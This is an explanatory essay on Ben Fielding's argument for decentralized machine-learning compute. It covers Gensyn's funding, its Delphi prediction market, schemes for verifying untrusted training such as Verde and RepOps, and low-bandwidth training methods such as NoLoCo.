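# Ben Fielding's case for decentralized machine-learning compute

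## Ben Fielding, Gensyn and the argument in outline

Ben Fielding is a machine-learning researcher and the chief executive of Gensyn, a London company that he and Harry Grieve founded in 2020. He argues that a handful of large companies dominate artificial intelligence mainly because they own the compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. He believes the right software could loosen their hold by connecting computers that belong to many people. Gensyn set out to write that software, which would let anyone rent out or hire a machine over its network without the two parties having to trust each other or an intermediary company.

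Whoever owns the compute has a lot of influence over which models get built, who may use them and at what price. Fortune (2025) observed that only the largest companies can compete at the leading edge, in a report on Pluralis Research, another startup that hopes to solve the problem with blockchains. Concentration also makes AI easier for governments to supervise, because inspectors can monitor a few enormous sites more easily than a million computers spread across people's homes. So if Fielding's plan worked, it would change who can supervise AI as well as who can build it.

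### Why training takes so many processors

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the data it receives, and the last layer produces an answer. Training is the search for parameter values that give good answers. With billions of parameters, trying values at random and keeping the best would take far too long.

The founders went through the alternative in a long interview in late 2022 for a blockchain podcast, Epicenter's *Gensyn*, of which Sunny, in *Transcribe Epicenter Interview with Gensyn Cofounders*, gives an unofficial text. Fielding's picture is a bumpy landscape in which height stands for error. The gradient, a signal that comes from calculus, gives the slope at the point where the model currently stands, and the training program takes a step downhill, a bigger one where the ground is steep. In symbols,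 with w for the parameters, L(w) for the error on a batch of examples and η for the step size, one step is

w ← w − η∇L(w)

and training repeats it many thousands of times. Almost all of the work is multiplication, which is why developers use graphics chips, or GPUs: they do huge numbers of multiplications at once.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model with 8 billion parameters that trains on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 5 × 10²² operations. One good data-center GPU, at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take nearly four years. A thousand of them would take about a day and a half if they never had to wait for one another, but in practice they do, so training takes longer. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, run jobs hundreds or thousands of times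 larger.

### From a noisy desk to Gensyn

Fielding ran into the shortage of computing power as a PhD student at Northumbria University, in northern England, where he started in 2015. He built a machine full of early GPUs and kept it under his desk, where it was loud enough to annoy the rest of the lab. Google's researchers were working on the same problem as him with thousands of GPUs. "I had lots of proposals, but I couldn't run them," he told the journalist Jeff Wilser in *Ben Fielding* (2025).

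The problem was neural architecture search, in which a program, instead of an engineer, designs the network. *Evolving Image Classification Architectures with Enhanced Particle Swarm Optimisation* (Fielding and Zhang, 2018) describes a search in which a group of candidate designs moves through the space of possible designs, each heading partly toward the best one it has found and partly toward the best the whole group has found. Candidates shared their trained parameters, so the program did not have to train every design from scratch. After 34 hours on one consumer graphics card, the resulting network misclassified 4.78% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small pictures. *Evolving and Ensembling Deep CNN Architectures for Image Classification* (Fielding, Lawrence and Zhang, 2019) combined several designs into one system and reduced the error to 4.27%, in 36 hours on the same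 kind of card. Both abstracts emphasise the single card, which fits his account of having worked with limited hardware. The results also complicate his later thesis somewhat, because they show that a clever method can make up for some missing hardware.

He finished the PhD in 2019, co-founded a data-privacy startup, and then joined Entrepreneurs First, a London program that accepts people before they have an idea and helps them find a co-founder. There he met Grieve, an econometrician who, according to the Entrepreneurs First profile, had led data research at the machine-learning startup Cytora.

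In the interview that Sunny transcribed, Grieve says he and Fielding were working with banks on federated learning before they turned to compute. In federated learning, each institution trains a model on its own data and the models are then merged, so the data never has to move. They came to think that getting hold of processors was the bigger problem. Grieve says they spoke to about 150 machine-learning researchers and engineers, most of whom struggled to reach the scale they wanted, and heard of people filling spare bedrooms with GPUs and fans. Founders' memories of their own customer interviews are weak evidence of a market's size, but few people in the field would dispute the shortage of processors.

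The blockchain came later still. Fielding says both men were skeptical at first, assuming, as engineers usually do, that an ordinary database would be enough. He changed his mind because of a problem with growth. If a company must approve every new supplier of compute, the network can grow only as fast as the company can process approvals. He and Grieve looked at research on verifiable computation, which covers ways to check that somebody else's computer did what it should, and found that every scheme they examined still needed a trusted third party to judge the result.

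A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep, with rules for agreeing on each new entry, so that no single owner can rewrite it. Fielding saw that these computers could together take the place of the judge. They can also hold a stake, which is a deposit that a participant loses if the network catches them cheating. Suppose that skipping a job saves a supplier $10 and that the network catches one cheat in twenty. Cheating then loses money on average if the stake is above $200. Fielding said in the same interview that the hard part is balancing deposits, penalties and rewards so that neither laziness nor malice is profitable.

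### The argument

Fielding's case is spread over several years of interviews. In order, it goes like this.

1. Compute is scarce. Machine learning, Fielding told Wilser, is "heavily constrained by its core resources", and hardware is the one he stresses most.
2. The scarcity protects the companies that already have the hardware. He calls it a "huge moat": a rival with a good idea cannot afford to try it, which is his own experience as a student made general.
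3. A lot of usable hardware sits idle. This step owes more to Grieve and to descriptions of the company than to Fielding. The profile by Entrepreneurs First mentions data-center GPUs and personal laptops. Grieve spoke in 2022 of interest from people who used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and still had the GPUs.
4. People can pool this hardware only if they can trust a stranger's work without a central judge. Fielding's reason is that a central gatekeeper limits growth. Grieve adds that a gatekeeper could switch people off.
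5. An open protocol, a set of public rules that any computer can follow, can supply the trust. Fielding describes software that makes a job give the same result on any device, software that lets devices talk to each other, and software for verification, which checks that a node (one participating computer) did the work it was paid for. The blockchain handles identity, payment and disputes. Gensyn published a first design in its litepaper of 2022.
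6. Therefore model-building can be open to everyone. Fielding puts this as a matter of entitlement: people "should have the right to build machine learning technologies."

Step 2 holds only if compute is the advantage that matters most, and frontier labs also have data, experienced staff and unpublished methods. The larger gap is between steps 5 and 6. Being able to trust a machine's work does not speed up its connection to other machines. A gaming PC in Leeds and another in Lima may both work correctly and still spend most of their time waiting for each other's gradients. The network would then be no use for training a large model, even though it had solved verification. The conclusion needs a further premise, that scattered machines can do roughly what a cluster does.

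The main engineering objection is that this premise is false, because frontier training needs thousands of fast chips packed close together so that they can constantly exchange data. The main governance objection is that, if the premise is true, dispersing training across many owners would weaken any oversight that relies on watching large concentrations of compute.

Fielding also argues for decentralization on safety grounds. When Gensyn raised its largest round, he said in a statement to The Block's *Blockchain-based marketplace for compute power Gensyn raises $43 million* (2023) that the best remedy for bias and misalignment is to let more people build models that reflect their views. In the Epicenter interview, he imagined the whole world training foundation models (large general models that others adapt) together, so that the models carry the biases of the global population instead of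 those of one Californian company. This is a reasonable point about whose opinions a model reflects, but safety researchers usually use "misalignment" to mean that a capable system pursues ends its own builders did not intend. It is hard to see how having more builders would fix that.

### Funding, testnet and mainnet

The funding history comes mostly from The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) and *Gensyn's Vision* (2026), a profile by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

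| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Pre-seed | $1.1 million | 7percent Ventures (named, not described as lead) |
| March 2022 | Seed | $6.5 million | Eden Block |
| June 2023 | Series A | $43 million | a16z crypto |
| October 2025 | Venture round | $16.7 million | a16z crypto |
| December 2025 | Public token sale | $11.7 million after refunds | none |

Binance names CoinFund as the seed round's lead, but Goodwin's *Gensyn Completes $43 Million Series A* (2023) names Eden Block. Goodwin is probably right, since it is the law firm that advised on the deal. The rows add up to about $79 million, so The Block's total of "over $78 million" includes the token sale as well as the investment rounds.

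The product took longer than the founders expected. Grieve said in late 2022 that a testnet, a trial blockchain on which no real money moves, would open early the next year, but it opened in March 2025. The design had changed by then too. In 2022 Fielding argued for building a separate blockchain, mainly for the freedom to change how it reaches agreement, but Gensyn now runs as a "layer 2", a chain that sits on top of Ethereum. Fielding described the testnet to Wilser as a minimal version of the eventual system, with a lasting identity for each participant in RL Swarm, Gensyn's experiment with models that learn from one another, and a way to settle disputes. Payments were to follow.

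How much training happened there is unclear. The Gensyn Foundation's *Gensyn Launches $AI Token Sale on Sonar* (2025) advertised more than 2 million trained models and 165,000 users. Binance's profile, published five months later, lists 230,000 "model trainings" on the testnet. Neither text defines its unit. A "trained model" may involve very little training, since Fielding's example of taking part was a MacBook that joins a swarm for an hour.

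The token sale offered 300 million tokens, 3% of the supply, in an auction whose top price matched October's valuation of $1 billion for all the tokens together. At that price the sale would have brought in $30 million. Buyers committed $16.14 million. Fielding's statement for the sale spoke of moving on to "real value and game theoretic security on mainnet", the mainnet being the live blockchain where stakes are worth something and losing one hurts. Binance dates its opening to 22 April 2026 and the token's release to 29 April. (The Block reported on the 22nd that Fielding still expected the mainnet "in the coming weeks", so the exact date is uncertain.)

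### Delphi and the turn to forecasting

The first application on the mainnet was Delphi, a prediction market rather than a market for training. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if a certain event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a collective estimate of about 30% probability. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two big platforms, choose the questions themselves, while Delphi lets users choose them, although only invited users could at launch. Whoever poses a question on Delphi earns 1.5% of the trading volume if the market settles successfully. Another 0.5% goes to the protocol, which uses it to buy Gensyn's token and destroys part of what it buys.

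An AI model decides who won. The creator picks the model before the market opens, its parameters are then fixed, and Fielding told The Block that anybody can rerun its reasoning with Gensyn's software and get an identical result. This reuses the older project's verification work and is the clearest link between the two. However, according to FalconX's *Innovations in Prediction Markets*, some markets settle with cloud models such as Claude, which users cannot rerun with any guarantee of the same answer. For the models that users can rerun, the creator collects the evidence by hand and adds it to the prompt, so a trader can check the computation but must still trust the creator's choice of evidence. Mavrou, in *How the Creator Economy and AI Could Reshape Prediction Markets*, raises much the same worry, that AI settlement moves the governance problem into model design and evidence selection.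 Fielding answers in that interview that the settling model has an easier job than forecasting, since it only has to reason about what has already happened.

Fielding links open compute to markets like Delphi, which he told The Block will in the long term be "the driver for autonomous machine learning". Models would train on decentralized GPUs and data, and their earnings from trading information would show whether they were improving. In its unsigned launch text, Gensyn (2026) adds that trades are public, so any model can train on them, and that models could buy information from people. Some sentences in that text, including one about "human-machine coevolution", are attributed to Fielding in the press release from Gensyn (2026), so it is not always possible to tell his words from the company's.

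There is a mathematical link as well. Gensyn's Marx Zang and Gabriel P. Andrade argue in *Prediction Markets are Learning Algorithms* that many such markets are formally equivalent to standard methods of online learning, in which a program updates its estimates as each new piece of data arrives. The best-known case is a market in which a formula sets the prices. If traders have bought qᵢ shares in outcome i, the price of that outcome is

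pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b)

where the constant b controls how fast prices move. A classic learning algorithm, multiplicative weights, uses the same expression to divide its confidence among several forecasters, with each one's running score in place of qᵢ. So a market of this kind really does learn, in a precise sense.

Delphi learns a short list of prices, which takes almost no processing power. It needs GPUs for inference, the running of finished models, when it settles a question, and Binance's account of the roadmap describes it as the network's main on-chain source of demand for inference. Fielding first wanted to build for the student with many proposals and one graphics card. That student needs to train models, and Delphi doesn't directly help with that. Fielding's answer depends on a later stage, in which trading profits pay for decentralized training, and that stage hasn't begun.

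The company has kept moving in the same direction. Gensyn now calls itself a "research and production lab" whose mission is to build "machines that predict the future", in an unsigned description that doesn't mention compute. In September 2026 it hired two specialists in prediction markets, Rafael Frongillo as head of research and Bo Waggoner as a researcher, and in October it published an essay on why such markets do not really pay for good forecasts. Gensyn still trains models, and by late November its news page was announcing that open-8b, an auditable model and the successor to open-1b, was in training. In August 2026, however, Gensyn's documentation carried a notice that no official swarms were running.

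## Paying strangers for computation: price and verification

### Forty cents an hour

Gensyn's *Litepaper* (2022) projected that an hour of computation equivalent to a V100's would cost about $0.40 on its network, compared with about $2 on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The V100 is a data-center GPU that Nvidia launched in 2017. Gensyn expected the cheap supply to come from Ethereum miners, who were earning $0.20 to $0.35 an hour from this kind of hardware and were about to lose that income because Ethereum was switching to a system that needs no mining.

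The size of the saving depends on what Gensyn's price is compared with. A stranger's machine can drop out halfway through a job, so it is fairer to compare it with the interruptible "spot" machines that cloud companies sell at a discount. Gensyn's table lists those at $0.90 an hour from AWS and $0.75 from Google, which reduces the saving from 80% to around half. The projection also assumes that former miners would accept roughly what mining had paid them, that enough of them owned GPUs suited to machine learning, and that verification would be cheap. Gensyn doesn't show how it reached the figure. But the table puts a single personal GPU at $0.28 an hour, and adding the 46% overhead that Gensyn measured for its verification scheme gives $0.41. If the 40 cents came from this calculation, the projected price depends directly on that overhead.

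The litepaper now opens with a notice that it is out of date, and no published price for a real training job has replaced the projection. In its token-sale announcement, the Gensyn Foundation promised a live network in which performance would be "priced transparently in real time", but the usage figures it gave came from the unpaid testnet. Gensyn has since archived RL Swarm and no longer maintains it. Its current developer tools are for inference, communication between AI agents, and trading on Delphi.

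### Why training is hard to check

Volunteer computing projects such as SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of alien life, had an easier problem because they could split the work into independent pieces and their unpaid volunteers had little reason to cheat. In training, each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so nobody can check step 600,001 without the exact state of the model after step 600,000. Paid nodes also have a reason to cheat, and a client can't tell by looking at the finished model whether a node ran all million steps or quit early.

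The client could pay a second node to repeat the job, but this doubles the cost, and somebody then has to check the second node. The client can fully trust only their own check, but they hired someone because they lack the hardware to do the job. Redoing the work on a blockchain is also impractical. Gensyn estimated that training a tiny network to recognise handwritten digits, which takes about eight minutes on a laptop, would take about 80 days on Ethereum and cost $32 million.

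Another option is to rely on the secure enclave that some processors contain, a sealed area that can confirm which program is running inside it. In the interview that Sunny transcribed, Grieve rejected this because it ties the network to particular manufacturers and so creates a new choke point. In the same conversation, Fielding called verification "extremely difficult" and gave that difficulty as a reason to build a network only for machine learning rather than for every kind of computation.

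### The 2022 design

The litepaper divides the work among four kinds of participant. A submitter posts and pays for a job, which consists of a model, settings and publicly accessible training data. A solver trains the model. A verifier reruns parts of the solver's work, and a whistleblower reruns parts of the verifier's.

The solver produces evidence by a method called proof-of-learning. At regular intervals it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters, along with a list of the training examples it used since the last one. The verifier loads the checkpoint W at step t, repeats the next k steps, and compares its own result W′ with the solver's. It accepts the segment if the two are close enough:

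‖W′(t+k) − W(t+k)‖ ≤ δ

The tolerance δ exists because honest runs on different machines don't produce exactly the same results. Verifiers set it beforehand by training the model several times with different random seeds and measuring how much the results differ.

If a whistleblower thinks a verifier got it wrong, the two enter a dispute that narrows the disagreement to one basic operation, which the blockchain then performs. But if the threat of being caught stops everyone from cheating, whistleblowers find nothing, earn nothing and stop looking, which makes cheating safe again. Gensyn borrowed a fix from an earlier project, Truebit. The protocol plants errors on purpose and pays a jackpot to whoever catches one. If checking a job costs $1 and one job in fifty contains a planted error, the jackpot has to be above $50 for checking to be worthwhile.

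Gensyn tested the design by simulating it in Python on one six-core Intel processor. The job was to train a small image classifier with 100 passes over MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the protocol added about 46% to the running time. Gensyn advertises this in its litepaper as a 1,350% improvement, but the comparison is with a Truebit-style scheme that uses seven verifiers. The gain is much smaller when compared with repeating the job once, which adds about 100%. A simulation on one processor also leaves out most of what makes the problem hard, such as chips that round numbers differently and people who try to cheat.

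The weak point is the tolerance δ, which can't be zero, so a cheat can hide any error that falls within it. Proof-of-learning verifiers also concentrate on the segments where the parameters changed most, so a cheat knows roughly where they will look. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Verde* that such methods "lack rigorous security guarantees", that other researchers had demonstrated many practical attacks, and that the methods are perhaps suitable only for low-value tasks. Fielding co-wrote the paper, so he has in effect withdrawn the central part of his company's first design.

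### When honesty pays

Whatever the method of checking, the network has to decide how often to use it. Suppose a job pays R and costs an honest node C, mostly in electricity. A lazy node skips the work and returns junk. With probability p somebody checks, and the cheat loses both the pay and a stake S. Honesty earns R − C, while cheating earns (1 − p)R − pS on average, so honesty pays when

p > C / (R + S)

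With pay of $10, costs of $8 and a stake of $70, p must exceed 8/80, or 10%. The network would then need to recheck slightly more than one job in ten instead of repeating them all. A larger stake would reduce the checking further, but to get p down to 1%, the owner of a gaming PC would have to lock up $790 to do a $10 job.

This only covers laziness. A saboteur might do the whole job, at full cost, but slip in a hidden flaw that is worth B to them if nobody notices. Deterring them requires p > B / (R + S + B). If the flaw is worth $1,000, p has to be about 93%, so the network must again check nearly everything. Stakes can therefore deter cheating on cheap, routine work at low cost, but they protect a valuable model much less when someone has a reason to corrupt it.

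The formula also assumes that a check never wrongly flags an honest node as cheating. Proof-of-learning might do so if an unusual chip's results drifted outside the tolerance, and few people would put up a stake that they could lose despite doing the work honestly.

### Verde: finding the first disagreement

Verde removes the tolerance. The client gives the same job to two or more nodes and accepts the result if their outputs match bit for bit. If they don't match, a referee only has to find the first step where the computations diverged and judge that step.

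Searching for the first bad step takes little communication because the nodes send hashes instead of full checkpoints. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. In a run of a million steps, the referee first asks both nodes for the hash at step 500,000. If the hashes match, the first bad step is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, about 20 halvings are enough to find it. Verde uses a faster variant in which the nodes send up to about a hundred hashes at a time, so a million steps would take three rounds.

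The nodes must rerun some of the training to produce the finer hashes. The rerun is less than 6% of the original job with 20 checkpoints per round and about 1% with 100. But for a model with 8 billion parameters, the extra checkpoints increase storage from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

A weak referee still can't rerun a whole training step of a large model, so a second phase repeats the search inside the step. The nodes list every operation in order, with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs. Sometimes the referee can decide from that entry alone, for example when one node used the wrong operation. Otherwise the referee reruns the operation, which according to Arun and colleagues takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

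The scheme guarantees that the right answer wins only if at least one of the nodes is honest. Two nodes that return the same wrong answer never trigger a dispute, and on an open network both may belong to the same person. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme needs plenty of nodes that are unlikely to collude or to share a data center. They also left the blockchain referee for later, because Ethereum's programming environment has no built-in support for the decimal arithmetic that neural networks use. This gap matters because Fielding's reason for using a blockchain was to replace the human judge. The unsigned summary in Gensyn's *Verde* mentions a jury of verifiers as an alternative.

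### Making different chips agree

All this fails if two honest nodes get different answers, and by default they do. Computers store most non-whole numbers in a format with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the pieces in an order that depends on its design, so two models of GPU end up with slightly different totals, which fail a test of bitwise agreement.

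Gensyn's Reproducible Operators (RepOps) replace standard operations with versions that always add numbers in the same order. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a separate sum. RepOps lets a chip calculate the entries in any order, or all at once, but adds the terms within each sum in a fixed sequence. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other reasons chips produce different results. Some chips multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each operation. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while most others keep them. RepOps makes every chip follow the same convention, often that of the least capable chip.

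The chips lose speed as a result. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer RepOps took than PyTorch, the standard machine-learning software, with both using 32-bit numbers:

| Model | GPU | Added time, inference | Added time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
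| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

The billion-parameter model slows down much more on the T4, a cheaper card with less memory, which is a problem for a project that hopes to use ordinary people's hardware. The added time also raises the price. At the litepaper's $0.28 an hour for a personal GPU, an hour's worth of work costs $0.47 with 67% added time, and running it on two nodes costs $0.94, slightly more than a spot machine from AWS. With the T4's 374% added time, the two-node cost is $2.65, more than the full AWS price. If the network repeats only one job in ten, the cost in the 67% case falls to about $0.51. These are rough sums that mix old prices with newer measurements, but they suggest that the 80% saving needed both good hardware and infrequent checking.

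### Other ways to check

In a 2024 academic scheme by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, the nodes instead calculate in 64-bit precision and round the result to 32 bits, which usually removes small discrepancies. The trainer records which way it rounded in borderline cases. Arun and colleagues estimate that the scheme takes 1.2 to 1.4 times the computing time of normal training for GPT-2, against roughly 1.6 times for RepOps on the billion-parameter Llama. They object that the extra digits may not absorb every discrepancy and that the method always needs a higher precision than the one in use. They also say it produces about 18 MB of rounding records per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or 18 terabytes over a million steps. Arun and colleagues are comparing a rival method with their own, but the 2024 scheme does appear to need less computing time.

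Zero-knowledge proofs are a more ambitious solution from cryptography. They let a node convince anyone that it followed the agreed procedure, without revealing its data or having a second node repeat the work. The client therefore doesn't have to rely on one checker being honest. But Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. For a network with 125 million parameters, they report that proving one training step takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, proving a million steps one after another would take more than 28 years.

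Proving only some of the steps, chosen at random after the trainer has committed to a record of the whole run, saves a lot of work. By June 2026 there were designs for doing this with the pre-training of frontier models. Sampling is much better at catching widespread cheating than a single altered step. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) worked out the odds for audits that rerun sampled steps, and the same arithmetic applies to proofs. If an auditor checks ten steps at random from a run of 200, the chance of finding at least one bad step is 5% when there is one and 41% when there are ten.

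Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching a cheat by checking more of the steps where the model's error or its parameters had moved in an unusual way. In two tests where the simulated cheat changed the step size, this cut the typical audit time by 49% and 67%. When the cheat skipped updates instead, the audit took 38% longer than with plain random sampling, because the skipped steps mostly looked normal. Even the time savings are somewhat overstated, because the researchers knew which steps they had tampered with when they chose the number of checks.

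### Receipts, and a model that anyone can audit

The first of these ideas to become a usable product was the Reproducible Execution Environment, or REE, which Gensyn's *machines that predict the future* dates to 17 March 2026. It covers inference only. A user runs a model and gets the output with a receipt that ties together the model, prompt, settings and result. Anyone else can then rerun the job on different supported hardware and compare the results. According to Gensyn, REE handles models of up to 72 billion parameters. Parts of the software are proprietary. Receipts from older versions may also fail on newer ones, because an update changed the last bits of one operation's results, so a person checking an old receipt may have to install the old software.

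Training came next with Open-1b, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters that Gensyn published in September 2026. It was trained on 400 billion tokens from four public collections. About 80% of the mix is web text, and the rest is code, science and mathematics. Gensyn released the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every hundred steps and a hash for every step. Fielding and Grieve co-authored the paper.

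Gensyn did the training on Google Cloud, not on strangers' computers. It used 48 H100s, fast data-center GPUs, in six machines, and the run took 29.5 days. Donaghy and colleagues say reproducible training took about five times as long as ordinary PyTorch would. That excludes the six seconds the cluster spent calculating hashes at each step, which raise the figure to nearly seven times. At the speed PyTorch reached on the same machines, the run would have taken about four days. The slowdown is much larger than the 67% in the Verde paper, probably because Verde used 32-bit numbers, while modern GPUs have special circuits for shorter formats that ordinary PyTorch uses very well. Donaghy and colleagues give no dollar figure, but the run used about 34,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost roughly $100,000 at an assumed $3 an hour.

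The model is weak even for its size, averaging 25.4 on a set of standard tests against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from 2025. Most of the gap probably comes from training data, since OLMo was trained on ten times as many tokens. Donaghy and colleagues say they used fewer partly because of the overhead. They also did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers to limit the slowdown, which gave the model a visibly higher error than a 16-bit version trained on the same data.

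Gensyn did make it possible for an outsider to replay any step on a single machine, including a Mac or a consumer Nvidia card, and check whether the hash matches. The auditing program computes each of the 48 GPUs' shares of the work in turn and adds up their gradients in the original order. Based on the paper's throughput figures, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and well over two years to replay the whole run, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few steps each.

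How much this proves depends on how many steps people check, and Donaghy and colleagues don't report a number for outside audits. If someone had tampered with just one of the 80,957 steps, a thousand random audits would have about a 1.2% chance of finding it, because the later steps would be computed correctly from the corrupted model and would pass. The auditors also rely on RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary library, and a mistake in it could produce the same wrong result on every machine.

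Even a complete audit only shows that the developer followed the published recipe. If the published data are full of propaganda, the model will learn from it and every hash will still match. Donaghy and colleagues say that auditing doesn't remove bias, although it lets people know exactly which data went in, and Xia and colleagues likewise exclude harmful data that the parties have openly agreed to use. A matching hash also doesn't show how the finished model behaves, for example whether it will help someone write malware, so people still have to test for that separately.

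Gensyn's *News* describes open-1b as a proof that the method is possible and open-8b, its successor now in training, as a model "we put to work". If the name means 8 billion parameters, training open-8b with the same recipe and amount of data would need about five times the computation. That would take nearly five months on the same 48 chips, unless RepOps has become faster.

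## Training large models over the internet

Fielding proposes connecting the machines people already own instead of building ever larger data centers. He told Wilser that if everyone adopted one communication standard, any compatible device could work with any other, much as computers do on the internet. *GPT@home*, an undated Gensyn essay, argues for training this way at greater length. Gensyn's site names no author, but a translated copy, *Is it feasible to crowdfund an AI model with crypto*, credits Fielding's colleague Jeff Amico, so its arguments aren't necessarily Fielding's own.

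### Why many researchers doubt it

Steffen Cruz, who works on decentralized training at the startup Macrocosmos, recalls in *Orion-100B* that a leading researcher told an audience such training was "like fighting gravity". The usual explanation for the difficulty is slow internet connections. GPUs in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, whereas a home connection typically uploads about 60 megabits a second. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, training the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek v3 in the ordinary way would take 5,000 years at that speed.

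Home computers are also unreliable. In ordinary training, every GPU waits for all the others at each step, so one failure stops the whole run. Even in a professionally run data center, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model. Memory is another limit. By Gensyn's figures, training GPT-4 took more than 10 terabytes of memory, enough to fill 125 H100s, and a gaming card has much less than an H100.

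Frontier training runs are also very large. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 2 million devices at its peak during the COVID pandemic. The 20,000 GPUs that trained GPT-4 had more than twice the project's processing power, and frontier clusters have grown much larger since.

### Sixteen seconds a step

*GPT@home* uses a model of 1 billion parameters to illustrate the problem of slow links. If each number in the gradient takes 2 bytes, a node has to send 2 gigabytes, or 16 gigabits, after every step. At 1 gigabit per second, this takes 16 seconds. A GPU that takes one second to compute a step would then spend 94% of its time waiting.

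If the nodes exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the 16-second transfer averages out to about 0.03 seconds per step. On a real home connection of 60 megabits per second, though, the transfer takes nearly four and a half minutes, or about half a second per step. At that speed, the transfer for a model with 70 billion parameters takes more than five hours.

The method behind this saving is DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023. Every node starts a round with the same parameters w and trains alone on its own share of the data for, say, 500 steps. Node i ends up with slightly different parameters wᵢ. The N nodes then average their changes and update the shared model:

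w ← w − α · (1/N) Σᵢ (w − wᵢ)

If α is 1, this averages the nodes' models. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries some of the previous round's movement into the next.

The nodes' copies of the model diverge as they train separately, and averaging them loses some of what they learned. Epoch AI reports only a small loss of quality with 500 steps between exchanges, but the loss grows with the number of nodes. Going from one node to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster. DiLoCo therefore suits a few powerful nodes better than many weak ones. It also requires each node to hold the entire model, so it doesn't solve the memory problem.

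### Gensyn's methods

In DiLoCo, all the nodes still have to exchange updates at the same time, so the fast ones wait for the slowest. *NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025) removes this common exchange. Each node instead averages with one randomly chosen partner and picks a new partner the next time, so information spreads through the network. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Gensyn, but Fielding was not a co-author.

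Let sᵢ be node i's parameters at the start of a round and dᵢ the difference between those and its parameters after training alone. With partner j, the node computes

δᵢ ← αδᵢ − β(dᵢ + dⱼ)/2 − γ(sᵢ − (sᵢ + sⱼ)/2)

and adds δᵢ to sᵢ. The α term is momentum, the β term applies the pair's average progress, and the γ term pulls the two models toward each other. When a model is split into groups of layers on different GPUs, NoLoCo also sends each batch of data along a random path through the copies, which mixes them further. The copies never become identical, but they draw together as the step size falls toward the end of training.

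Kolehmainen and colleagues trained models of three sizes for 25,000 steps, comparing NoLoCo with DiLoCo and with a standard data-center method that synchronizes constantly. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. These are some of the results with 16 copies training in parallel.

| Model size | Training text | Standard | DiLoCo | NoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
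| 125 million | Web pages | 29.1 | 39.1 | 37.7 |
| 1.3 billion | Web pages | 18.8 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| 6.8 billion | Web pages | 15.7 | 17.3 | 16.6 |
| 6.8 billion | Reddit | 16.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

NoLoCo usually performed slightly better than DiLoCo and always worse than standard training. Among models trained on web pages, the gap to standard training was 30% for the smallest but only 6% for the largest, which is encouraging for training larger models.

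The speed test used the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs. At 100 megabits per second, a step took 15 seconds with NoLoCo, 62 with DiLoCo and about 90 minutes with the standard method. NoLoCo took 1.6 seconds per step at data-center speed, so the slow links made it about nine times slower. The fourfold lead over DiLoCo is somewhat generous, because both methods exchanged updates every 100 steps in this test, whereas NoLoCo exchanged them every 50 in the quality tests above. At that rate, its lead would be about twofold. The GPUs were all H100s with artificially slowed connections, so the test didn't measure performance on ordinary personal computers.

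Gensyn's blog briefly describes three more of its papers, which address other parts of the problem. SkipPipe is for models split into stages on different nodes, where a batch normally passes through every stage in order. It lets batches skip some layers, and a scheduling algorithm chooses the routes to save time and cope with failures while harming learning as little as possible.

CheckFree recovers when a node disappears along with its part of the model. It does this without the usual precautions of regularly saving copies or having several nodes do the same work.

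Diverse Expert Ensembles trains expert models separately and combines them afterwards, which avoids most communication. The paper reports benefits from giving the experts different sizes and amounts of training, which suits a network where some machines are much stronger than others.

### RL Swarm

Gensyn's best-known public experiment, RL Swarm, starts with models that somebody else has already trained. It improves them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. Fielding called it "a somewhat hacky demo" when he spoke to Wilser. Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, describe the algorithm, SAPO. Fielding is one of the fifteen authors but not one of the five primary contributors. Each round goes like this:

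1. A node picks some questions whose answers a program can check, and its model writes several answers to each.
2. The node shares some of the questions, with their correct solutions and its model's answers, as plain text.
3. It assembles a training set from its own answers and a sample of other nodes' answers.
4. It scores them all and updates its own model, treating the borrowed answers as if that model had written them.

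Text is small, and any language model can read it, so the nodes don't need fast links or matching hardware.

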